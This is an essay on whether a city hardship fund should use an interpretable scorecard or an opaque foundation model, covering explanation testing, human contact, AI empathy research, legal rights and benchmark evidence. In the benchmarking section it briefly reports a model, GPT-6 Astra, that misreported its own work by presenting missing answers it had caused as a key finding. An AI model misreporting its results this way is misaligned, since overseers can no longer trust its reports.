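| What refused applicants receive | Appeals by people rightly refused | Appeals by people wrongly refused | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1,140 | 60 | 140 |
| A convincing but unfaithful explanation | 760 | 40 | 160 |
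| A faithful explanation | 570 | 120 | 80 |

Without explanations, 30% of each group appeal. An unfaithful explanation reassures everyone equally, so the rate falls to 20% in both groups. The city hears 400 fewer appeals and may conclude that its letters are working, but 20 more people go without money they were entitled to. A faithful explanation lets people tell whether the city made a mistake. In the table, the appeal rate is then 15% among people who were rightly refused and 60% among those who were wrongly refused. The city hears even fewer appeals and corrects twice as many mistakes as it did without explanations.

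The city therefore can't judge its letters by how many people appeal or how satisfied they are. Its audits would have to include refusals that nobody appealed and check whether the people with good grounds to appeal were the ones who did.

### A short test

The city can run the following test on a sample of files before it signs the contract, and later on any disputed refusal. The test requires a fixed version of the model but no access to the weights.

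1. Change the stated reason and see whether the output changes. If the explanation blames our applicant's job-loss date, correct the date and leave the rest of the file alone. If it gives several reasons, change them separately and then together, because at the "either" bank no single change would have helped. It's also worth adding the stated reason to a similar file that the model approved. If removing the reason never reverses a refusal and adding it never causes one, the explanation is probably false.

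2. Repeat the case. Karvonen and colleagues ran each version 30 times. They counted an edit as effective if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. The city could borrow these thresholds and treat anything in between as unclear. Even if all 30 runs end in refusal, the true chance of approval could still be nearly 10%. The city should also make a change that ought not to matter, such as putting the documents in a different order. If that changes the result as much as correcting the date did, the date doesn't explain much.

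3. Compare methods. Get feature scores from two tools with the same baseline, and set them beside the model's written reasons and the results of the edits. Where they conflict, trust the edits. Then plant a cue in 100 old files, such as a note that a colleague has already recommended refusal. Count how often it changes the recommendation, and how often the written reasons mention it in those cases.

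4. Ask whether an affected person could act on the result. Show the letter to a few former applicants or to staff at an advice centre, and ask what they would do next. Nobody can do much with "employment history: 0.5". If the letter explains that the form puts her last day at work 95 days before she applied, and that the limit is 90, she'll know to look for her payslip.

Each automated investigation by Karvonen and colleagues involved 5 to 15 experiments and cost about one or two dollars. Long files would cost more, but the city could probably afford to do this for every appeal. If an explanation fails the test, the city shouldn't send it. Instead, a caseworker should decide the application from scratch and write down her own reasons.

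## Deciding where people need contact with a person

A caseworker who decides an application from scratch often talks to the applicant. Some applicants would value that conversation even if it ended in a refusal, while others would happily skip it if the money arrived sooner. The city can't pay for every conversation, so it has to work out which ones matter and what people get from them.

Human connection is the value people find in being attended to, understood and answered by another person. For her book *The Last Human Job* (2024), the sociologist Allison Pugh spent years interviewing and observing people whose work depends on it, in fields such as teaching, health care and therapy. She calls what they do "connective labor", which she defines in UVA Today's *Q&A* as seeing another person and having that person feel seen. Public Books' *The Unique Magic That Happens When Two People Come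 Together* lists its components as empathetic listening, managing emotions, and "witnessing", which means reflecting back to someone what one has seen in them. The workers benefit too, according to a review in La Vie des idées (2025), because the other person values them in return.

Pugh's research is good evidence of what such contact consists of. The city can't use it to work out how much applicants would lose if a machine took over, partly because a hardship fund offers several kinds of contact at once.

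### What our applicant gets from a phone call

Suppose our applicant phones the fund before the city decides her case. She talks about her landlord and the job she lost, and mentions in passing that she worked a week longer than she wrote on the form. The caseworker notices because that week is worth two points. Listening to her allowed the caseworker to correct an error. Telling somebody about a bad month may also have helped her, and she would have had that benefit even if the date on the form had been right.

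She also wants the city to treat her as an individual. The scorecard does this badly because it has no line for looking after a sick father, so a caseworker who follows it strictly can sympathise but can't give her a point for it. The foundation model reads her own description of her life and could in principle take her father into account, but she has no way to tell whether it did.

A caseworker who tells the applicant "I refused this because you have three points and need five" is vouching for the decision and the reason for it. The applicant can argue with her, and the caseworker may have to admit that she was wrong. A computer can print the same sentence in a letter without anyone having to defend it or admit a mistake.

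A continuing relationship would help if she applied again next winter, because a caseworker who remembered her wouldn't make her repeat her story. A database could also store the story, but it can't feel bound by a promise to look out for the landlord's letter. But most people who apply to a hardship fund hope never to come back, so a continuing relationship matters less here than at a school or a family doctor's practice.

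### An opaque model and an absent person

Organisations often cut staff when they install a foundation model, which makes it easy to blame the model's opacity for everything people dislike about the result. The city could change the system without removing the caseworker, and vice versa.

| | Scorecard | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker talks to our applicant | Someone listens, explains the three points and can correct the date | Someone listens but can't say why the system recommended a refusal |
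| She deals only with a website | She can read the exact reason, but nobody listens | Nobody listens, and she gets no reliable reason |

Opacity harms connection when a caseworker has to pass on a decision that she can't explain. If our applicant asks whether the money from her sister counted against her, the caseworker can only say that she doesn't know. Training in empathy may help her say this kindly, but it won't give her an answer. The city can avoid this by letting the caseworker decide the case again herself, since she would then have her own reasons to give.

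Removing the caseworker does harm even if the system is the scorecard. The website can show our applicant every point and the date it used, but she has nobody to tell about her father. If researchers solved interpretability, the foundation model could give her reasons as clear as the scorecard's, but she would still have no caseworker to call.

Nevada has planned something close to the hardship fund. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes how the state wanted to use AI to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. The tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee then reviews the recommendation and signs it if she agrees. If she doesn't, she revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy.

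Under the plan, claimants in Nevada would still get a hearing where a person listens to them. But a referee who spends five minutes on a case will struggle to defend the reasons for the decision, and disagreeing with it makes more work for everybody than signing it. The referee would be less able to answer a claimant's questions, though the claimant might not notice until she asked one.

### "Reducing a human being to a percentage"

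Some people object to automated decisions even when they understand them. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people in a small British city while they read 15 invented cases each. In every case a computer had decided against somebody, for example by refusing a loan or a promotion. One participant complained that the system was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignoring the actual ability of the man in the case. Another felt there was no "sense of negotiation".

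The participant who complained about the percentage understood the explanation, which gave a success rate for similar people, but disliked the use of other people's records to judge this man. A more interpretable model would have made the same objection easier to raise.

Changing the style of explanation didn't help much either. The researchers gave 325 people online a set of similar cases with one of four styles of explanation, or with none. The style mostly made no significant difference to how just the decisions seemed. It did matter to 65 other people who compared all four styles for the same decision, and explanations that pointed to one similar past customer generally made the decision seem least just. But a refused applicant normally gets only one letter, so the city shouldn't expect rewording that letter to fix the problem.

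Every decision in the study came from a computer, which is an important gap because some participants might have objected just as strongly to a bank manager who went by statistics. Others thought fairness hardly applied to a machine that was only doing what it was supposed to. The cases were also hypothetical, so nobody had lost money.

In one experiment from *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered about 200 business students a free assessment of their stress levels. About 40% signed up if a doctor would make the diagnosis and about 26% if a computer would, although the researchers said both had the same record of accuracy. They attributed much of this resistance to "uniqueness neglect", people's belief that a machine will overlook what is special about their case. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted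 more. The resistance faded when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, or when the AI only advised a doctor who made the decision.

This belief is sometimes wrong. A hurried caseworker with five lines to fill in may overlook far more of our applicant's life than a model that reads all her letters. But the city would have to show her that, for example by letting her write a paragraph about anything the form leaves out and having a caseworker tell her what difference it made.

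### The same words from a person and from a machine

AI often writes kinder messages than people do, which is a harder problem for defenders of human contact. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht showed 556 people replies to descriptions of good and bad experiences. The readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than carefully selected human ones, including replies by trained crisis responders.

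Those readers were judging messages to somebody else. Yin, Jia and Wakslak tested recipients in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). Participants described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply written by either a person or an AI. The researchers varied the label separately, so some participants believed an AI's reply came from a person, and others believed a person's reply came from an AI. Participants felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed that one had.

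When messages were honestly labelled, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt about equally heard by the AI and by a person. So a city that replaced a caseworker's sympathetic messages with honestly labelled AI messages might see no change in its satisfaction scores.

In the nine studies of *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues gave 6,282 participants replies written by AI and labelled them as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants rated the same kind of reply as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a human had written it. The researchers traced the difference mainly to replies that shared the person's feelings or expressed care. Participants who suspected that the "human" had used AI also gave lower ratings. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on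 human connection*, some people would wait days or weeks for a human reply instead of getting an immediate one from a chatbot.

The label has a smaller effect than these results may suggest. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,050 people read medical advice attributed to a human, an AI, or a human with AI help. The human label raised empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations compared with the AI label. At that size, a randomly chosen reader who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader who saw the AI label about 58% of the time. Advice attributed to a human with AI help rated no higher than advice attributed to AI alone, so having a caseworker approve a model's letters may not make them seem more empathetic to the people a city sends them to.

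An organisation could exploit these findings by lying. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025) compared replies by ChatGPT and by physicians on an online forum. The chatbot's replies scored 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60, and replies scored higher when readers thought a physician had written them. Chatbot replies that the researchers passed off as a physician's scored highest. The city could get the highest ratings by signing the model's letters with a caseworker's name, but our applicant would wrongly believe that somebody had thought about her.

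Most of these experiments assigned people a source, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let them choose between human and AI replies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Across four studies with 152, 196, 195 and 148 participants, people chose a human reply between 57% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies they chose as more empathetic than the human ones, and said the AI replies made them feel more heard. The pattern held in the last study, where participants wrote about their own lives and later received replies to what they had written.

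A preference of about 58 to 42 is real but modest. In two of the studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. The size of AI's lead in empathy ratings also depended heavily on the quality of the human replies. Replies by student research assistants scored 0.83 points below AI on a seven-point scale, but the gap was only 0.18 points when Wenger and colleagues used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality. AI had no robust lead over these better replies in how connected people felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed.

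All of this research concerns written messages of comfort or medical advice, mostly from strangers. None of the responders had the power to grant or refuse anything. Our applicant might be content with sympathy from a chatbot and still want a person to answer for the refusal. We can't tell from these experiments, because no participant needed to hold the responder accountable for anything.

Attitudes may also change with use. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* (2026), 52 people rated the technology's empathy at 67.8 after five days of friendly conversations with a chatbot, compared with 51.6 after keeping a journal. Their trust in chatbots didn't change. Individual reactions still vary widely. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (2026), some users of a stress chatbot found its "mimicking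 empathy" annoying, while another knew it was a bot but felt it was "trying to be understanding". Because reactions differ, the city would do better to offer applicants a choice than to guess what the average applicant likes.

### When a machine is easier to talk to, or nobody else is there

Some applicants find it harder to deal with a person. Someone whose bank statements show gambling debts, for example, may dread explaining them to a caseworker. Gale Lucas and colleagues tested this kind of reluctance in 2014 with 239 people, who talked to an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid to disclose things about themselves and showed more sadness.

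Young people report something similar about AI companions, chatbots they treat as friends. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of respondents had an AI companion, and most of them found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives.

Opening up may also help regardless of who seems to be listening. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 25-minute conversation about personal matters helped people as much when they thought their partner was an AI as when they thought it was human. But humans wrote the replies in both conditions, so the experiment tested the effect of people's beliefs about their partner, not the quality of a real chatbot.

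The hardship fund could let applicants explain embarrassing circumstances to a chatbot first, but it would have to tell them who will read the conversation. Otherwise, applicants who confide in the chatbot because they think no person is listening would be misled if a caseworker later read the transcript.

Comparing a chatbot with an attentive caseworker is also wrong for many services. An applicant awake with worry at two in the morning can't reach a caseworker, and one who speaks little English may have to wait weeks for an interpreter. Medical Xpress' *Artificial intelligence can help people feel heard, study finds* (2024) suggests that AI could offer cheap support to people who have no one to provide it. Pugh herself admits in Stanford Center on Longevity's *Five Questions* that people do feel seen and heard by machines, but she worries that the companies building them are profit-making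 and want users to stay on for hours.

That worry applies less to a city, which gains nothing from keeping anyone chatting. But a city could use "better than nobody" as a permanent excuse. If the city cuts its team to two caseworkers, applicants will face long waits, which will make the chatbot look like a great improvement.

### Companions, loneliness and cause

People sometimes argue against chatbots in public services by pointing to loneliness, and a survey published in November 2026 seems to support them. The polling company Gallup and a research centre at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

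The survey can't show that AI companions made young people lonely, as the researchers warned. It measured companion use and loneliness at the same time, so lonely people may have turned to chatbots, or something else may have caused both. For example, young people without a trusted adult outside the family were much more likely to lack friendships of every kind, which might have made them both lonelier and keener on a chatbot. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so few had replaced all their friends with software.

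To learn what effects AI use has on people, researchers have to change how they use it and see what happens. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, and blocked more than 30 assistants in the participants' browsers. A random half stopped for two weeks and the rest for a day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people face to face. Time spent working didn't change noticeably.

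These people mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company. Some said that when they didn't have it, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. So people can benefit from talking to someone even when they only want an answer, and they may not miss these conversations until they have them again.

The effect was small, and general emotional well-being didn't change significantly. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the study ended, but only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. It would make more sense for the city to keep the counter open for those who want it than to make people queue there in the hope of curing their loneliness.

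### A right to a human decision

If contact matters this much to some people, perhaps they should have a legal right to it. The GDPR already contains a partial one. When it permits a solely automated decision because of a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* objects that this requires a human reviewer without ensuring that the review is good.

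Supporters of a broader right to a human decision usually argue from what judging a person involves. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so listing the failings of human judges is not enough to defend a machine. A caseworker knows what it is like to be cold or ashamed. She can also recognize a case that the rule-makers did not foresee and ask her manager for an exception.

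The legal scholar Aziz Huq disagrees in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examines the possible justifications for such a right and finds each inadequate. Whether a human or a machine makes more mistakes or shows more prejudice depends on the case. Human officials often give poor reasons to people who want an explanation, and can't see all their own motives. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one that keeps errors and discrimination within proper limits. The Regulatory Review adds that the public may one day demand that governments use AI.

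Huq's argument is strong where only the result matters. If the model wrongly refused fewer people than caseworkers did, requiring caseworkers to decide every case would leave some applicants without money they were entitled to, and it would be little comfort to them that a person had made the mistake.

But Huq's proposal deals with the quality of the decision, and our applicant also wants somebody to hear her and answer her. She could have that even if the model made the first decision. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside rules for whole systems. A city could combine this right with Huq's standard by testing the model as strictly as he wants and letting every refused applicant talk to someone who can reverse the refusal. Some people will still object on moral grounds that no machine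 should judge a person in the first place, and neither a very accurate model nor an experiment on message labels could change their minds.

A right to human contact also affects who gets it, because without one, organisations tend to reserve their staff for customers who can pay or make trouble. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook had exempted millions of prominent users from its normal enforcement, often sending their posts to human reviewers while automated systems dealt with everybody else. People who need a hardship grant are among the least likely to get such treatment.

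### Rules and companies that brought people back

Some lawmakers have given people a right to reach a person rather than a right to a human decision. Under an EU directive on financial contracts sold at a distance, which has applied since June 2026, a consumer who deals with a chatbot or similar tool can ask for a human before signing, so that she gets an adequate explanation of what she is buying. Spain adopted a customer service law in December 2025 that stops large companies and providers of basic services from relying on automated answers alone. Callers who ask for a person should normally reach one within three minutes. The government said the law would address long waits and calls that never got past a machine. Neither law covers a city's hardship fund, but a city could easily adopt the same standard.

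Companies have also brought back human agents on their own initiative. The Swedish payments firm Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human.

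Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed them within weeks and apologised. The staff's union said calls were increasing and managers had to answer phones. The bank admitted that it hadn't properly considered everything relevant to the cuts.

The bank's reversal had more to do with workload than with human connection, and a better bot might have made the cuts possible. Klarna's reversal is more relevant because Siemiatkowski thought customers should know a person was available, though he was talking partly about the brand. A city that copies these companies should first check whether its applicants are complaining about the lack of a person or about a chatbot that doesn't work.

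### Questions for sorting the tasks

The city can start by asking whether our applicant would lose anything if the system gave her the right answer at once, with nobody involved. Hardly anyone wants to discuss the fund's opening hours with a caseworker, so contact there is only a way to get information. But if she would still want to speak to somebody after a correct refusal, the contact is part of the service.

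Someone who has to tell the city something that no form asks about needs a good listener, but the city should let them choose whether to begin with a person or a machine, since some people confide more easily in a machine.

If she needs someone to change the decision, apologise or make an exception, only a person with the authority to do so can help her. A friendly member of staff without that authority will probably make her angrier.

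An applicant may need contact with a person if she will deal with the service again and it would help if somebody there knew her. This may be true of only a few hardship applicants, such as people whose illness brings them back every winter.

The last question is who would otherwise talk to her, and when. An immediate answer from a machine may help her more than one from a caseworker in three weeks, provided she can still talk to the caseworker.

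| Task at the hardship fund | What contact is for | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, progress of an application | A means | Machine, with a phone number for those who want one |
| Filling in the form | Usually a means | Applicant's choice of machine or person |
| Approving a clear case | A means | Fastest reliable method, followed by a letter |
| Explaining a refusal | Part of the service | Call from a caseworker who can reopen the case |
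| Hearing an appeal | Part of the service | Panel that meets the applicant and decides afresh |
| Helping someone who returns every winter | Part of the service | The same caseworker where possible |

Contact takes much less staff time if the city sorts the tasks first. A 15-minute call to each of the 10,000 applicants would take 2,500 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time caseworkers. If the city refuses 4,000 people and calls only them, it needs 1,000 hours. Some people won't pick up, and others will prefer a letter. Calls will take longer if the caseworker has to investigate an opaque model before she can explain the decision.

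## Measuring how much performance is at stake

Before the city turns down the foundation model, it should find out how much better the model is than the scorecard. A vendor will usually quote one accuracy figure, but the city needs to know the difference between the two systems on its own applications, and how much of that difference remains after appeals.

### Two thousand old files

The city can take 2,000 old applications and ask experienced caseworkers to decide each one again from the documents, without seeing what either system recommended. It then runs the scorecard and the model on the same files and compares both with the caseworkers' answers. It shouldn't use the original decisions as the correct answers. If caseworkers used to miss payslips at the back of a file, a model that found them would look wrong.

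The sample has to be large because the two systems will agree about most people. Suppose the scorecard, filled in from the application form, wrongly refuses 9% of applicants and the model wrongly refuses 7%. In 500 files, that is 45 wrong refusals against 35. Suppose also that both systems fail on 20 of those files, the scorecard alone on 25, and the model alone on 15. If the systems were equally good, each of the 40 files where only one failed would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15% of the time. With 2,000 files and the same rates, the split would be 100 to 60, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 500 samples.

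Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly tests models on its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher picked three tasks that staff had done and gave them to AI agents. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version from October, with six models and 11 tasks. Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to one another. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average.

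Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure, because somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and now partly automates that step.

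By November newer models were available, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six in the next round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of public benchmarks. A buyer who looked only at the index would have thought the choice between them didn't matter.

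### Right once, or right every time

Another test from the same month ranks those two models in the opposite order. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four slight variations on one task. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly four times each.

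The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they passed only 86% of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92% and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 74%.

If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The real results are better because errors cluster on particular questions. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every attempt, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. The city could catch many of the inconsistent answers by running each file several times and sending any file with mixed results to a caseworker, but this wouldn't expose mistakes that the model makes every time.

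These scores don't predict how often a model would fail on hardship applications, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that at least one model had got wrong. But some of the detail is useful to a buyer. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the city should include photographed payslips and bad scans in its sample. Performance also depends heavily on how much reasoning the customer pays for. Turning down this setting on Gemini 4 Carbon cut the share of maths and rule-following families that it passed from 97.5% to 55.1%. A vendor could therefore demonstrate a model at a more expensive setting than the one it delivers.

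People working alone with pen and paper also made mistakes, correctly answering 91% of the questions they were given from the final set. The city should therefore have several caseworkers review some of the same files and see how often they disagree. Otherwise, it will compare the model with caseworkers who never make mistakes.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that organisations should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She disputes the assumption, held by many engineers, that a model has to become harder to understand as it becomes more accurate. In the 2019 journal version, she wrote that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables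 with meaningful columns such as age or months of rent arrears.

One of her examples is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On records from Broward County, Florida, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information.

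*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model. It also observes that most people never try to build an interpretable one. If that is right, part of the apparent gap in accuracy comes from this lack of effort.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr, offers a mathematical reason for the good results. Many models can fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. A larger set is more likely to include a model that someone can read. Nobody can list the whole set in most real problems, but if several very different standard methods all score about the same, the set may be large and a readable model is worth looking for.

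Random noise in the data also helps simple models match complicated ones, according to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illnesses and job losses that nobody can foresee, which leaves less for a complicated model to find. This argument doesn't fully apply to the hardship fund, because the city wrote the rule itself, so the scorecard produces wrong refusals only when the facts entered into it are wrong.

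*It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), by Andrew Bell and colleagues, questioned an assumption that both camps share, that interpretable models are easier to understand. The researchers measured how well people understood different models in two public-policy settings, partly by asking them to predict a model's output or pick out its most important input. People understood opaque models about as well as supposedly interpretable ones, and the study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and how well people understood a model. Extra information about a model sometimes seemed to confuse people. The city therefore shouldn't assume that applicants will understand a scorecard just because it is short.

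### New models for tables

Much of this dispute predates foundation models for tables, which developers train on enormous numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A bank can then give such a model records of its past borrowers, including who repaid, and without further training the model predicts whether new borrowers will repay.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The newest tabular models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, did best on average, and their lead was largest where data were scarce or very few borrowers had defaulted. *TabTune* (2025) reports a typical accuracy gain of two to four percentage points over older methods.

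These older methods are mostly boosted trees, such as XGBoost, which add up the results of many small decision trees. They are also usually far too complicated to read. Comparing a table model with boosted trees therefore shows which of two opaque systems is more accurate, but not how much accuracy is given up for interpretability.

| Data | Table foundation model | Alternative | Can people read the alternative? |
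|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 49 datasets | 0.854 | 0.828 (XGBoost) | No |
| Diabetes | 0.842 | 0.828 (XGBoost) | No |
| Intensive care, MIMIC database | 0.792 | 0.819 (XGBoost) | No |
| Intensive care, eICU database | 0.759 | 0.792 (XGBoost) | No |
| Heart attacks, US health survey | 0.844 | 0.843 (explainable boosting machine) | Yes |

Higher scores are better, but scores in different rows may not be comparable. The average comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) and the next three rows from *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026). Even between opaque systems, the newer one doesn't always score higher.

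The last row is the most relevant to an organisation that wants to read its model. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten kinds of model to identify which of 442,067 Americans had ever had a heart attack. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who has had one above a randomly chosen person who hasn't. The readable model was an explainable boosting machine. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains that this kind of model adds up a separate contribution from each fact about a person, so anyone can see exactly how much each fact counted. The boosting machine's score was within 0.001 of the best foundation model's. It assessed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the foundation model took about 19 minutes.

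The choice of data mattered much more. All ten models scored around 0.89 until the researchers removed two inputs, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which people often have because of a heart attack. Every model's score then fell by about 0.05, roughly 50 times the gap between the readable model and the best opaque one. A vendor's high score may similarly depend on information that the city won't have when it makes the decision.

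The readable model also detected a smaller share of heart attacks in women (75%) than in men (89%). The researchers nearly closed the gap by editing the model. However, setting different thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and it worked for XGBoost too, so repairing this kind of unfairness doesn't require a readable model.

One survey can't establish how much performance readable models lose on all tabular data. In the 16 drug-research tasks described in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), opaque models were more accurate than readable ones, but the difference was limited. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable that matched XGBoost on some tabular datasets and performed slightly worse on others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets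 and found that those designed to keep the model short took much longer to train.

Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that a trade-off exists only when two goals conflict and neither option is good enough on both. They think that once an organisation has specified what it wants a model for, it can often find one that satisfies both goals, or see that one option is clearly better, without appealing to moral values. When the data is a table of facts about people, it is sensible to build the best readable model possible and compare its performance with that of the uninterpretable one.

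### Letters, photographs and open-ended work

The gap is much larger when the information isn't in a table. The scorecard can't process our applicant's final payslip, which is a photograph, or her account of the past three months, which is two pages of prose. A readable program could search letters for words like "eviction", but it would misclassify "my landlord has decided not to evict us after all". A foundation model would usually get this right.

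For open-ended work, there may be no interpretable model to compare with an opaque one. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and people compare the results with those of a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent in July 2026 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the test began. That is still a small share, but a points scorecard can't design a poster or edit a video, so an organisation that rejected opaque models for such work would have to rely entirely on people.

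Some researchers have tried a compromise for images. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, so a user can see, for example, that its beak resembled a beak in a training picture. The comparison is easy to follow, but a conventional neural network still determines what counts as a resemblance.

The hardship fund could try something similar. The model would read the documents and fill in the five facts, and the scorecard would add up the points. Each fact would appear beside an image of its source page so that a caseworker could check it. The city should test this arrangement on the same 2,000 files. Since the scorecard's mistakes come from wrong facts, it might keep most of the larger system's advantage. It would lose that advantage wherever the model misread a page and nobody checked.

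### Language models built to be readable

Ideally, the city could buy a language model that was interpretable from the start. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build small ones in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). In an ordinary language model, each artificial neuron is connected to thousands of others. The researchers forced almost all of these connections to zero during training, then removed every part of the model that a particular task didn't need.

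The circuits that remained were sometimes simple enough to follow. In one task, the model had to finish a line of code by closing quoted text with the right quotation mark. It used one component to detect quotation marks and another to tell single from double ones, and a later step copied the right type to the end. For a given level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

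Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of equal ability. If an ordinary model could read a hardship file for ten cents, a sparse model might cost $10 to $100 per file, and nobody has yet built one that could do the job. The researchers also had trouble keeping larger models readable.

In February 2026 the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that passes its predictions through concepts people can inspect. The company said the model achieved about 90% of the capability of comparable models. This is a far smaller loss than in earlier work, but people also learn less about the model, since a list of concepts doesn't explain why it refused a request.

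### Aspirin and the lethal prejudice

Hospitals face the same choice with more at stake. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already use treatments nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. When an opaque model detects more disease than a readable one, patients will die if a hospital insists on the readable one. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that its benefits make up for the risk.

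Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that preferring accuracy to interpretability could be lethal too. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if people act on it properly, and doctors may ignore a system they can't understand. Some doctors don't want maximum accuracy. One pathologist in a study they cite only needed software to point out suspicious areas, which the pathologist would examine anyway. A less accurate system that doctors interpret well could therefore leave patients healthier.

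The argument from doctors' preferences is the weaker part of this reply. If doctors reject a better tool out of prejudice, a hospital could train them instead of buying a worse one. The stronger part is that a more accurate model may not make patients healthier. Doctors trusted aspirin because it relieved their patients' pain, whereas an accuracy score measures only how often a model gave the right answers about stored cases.

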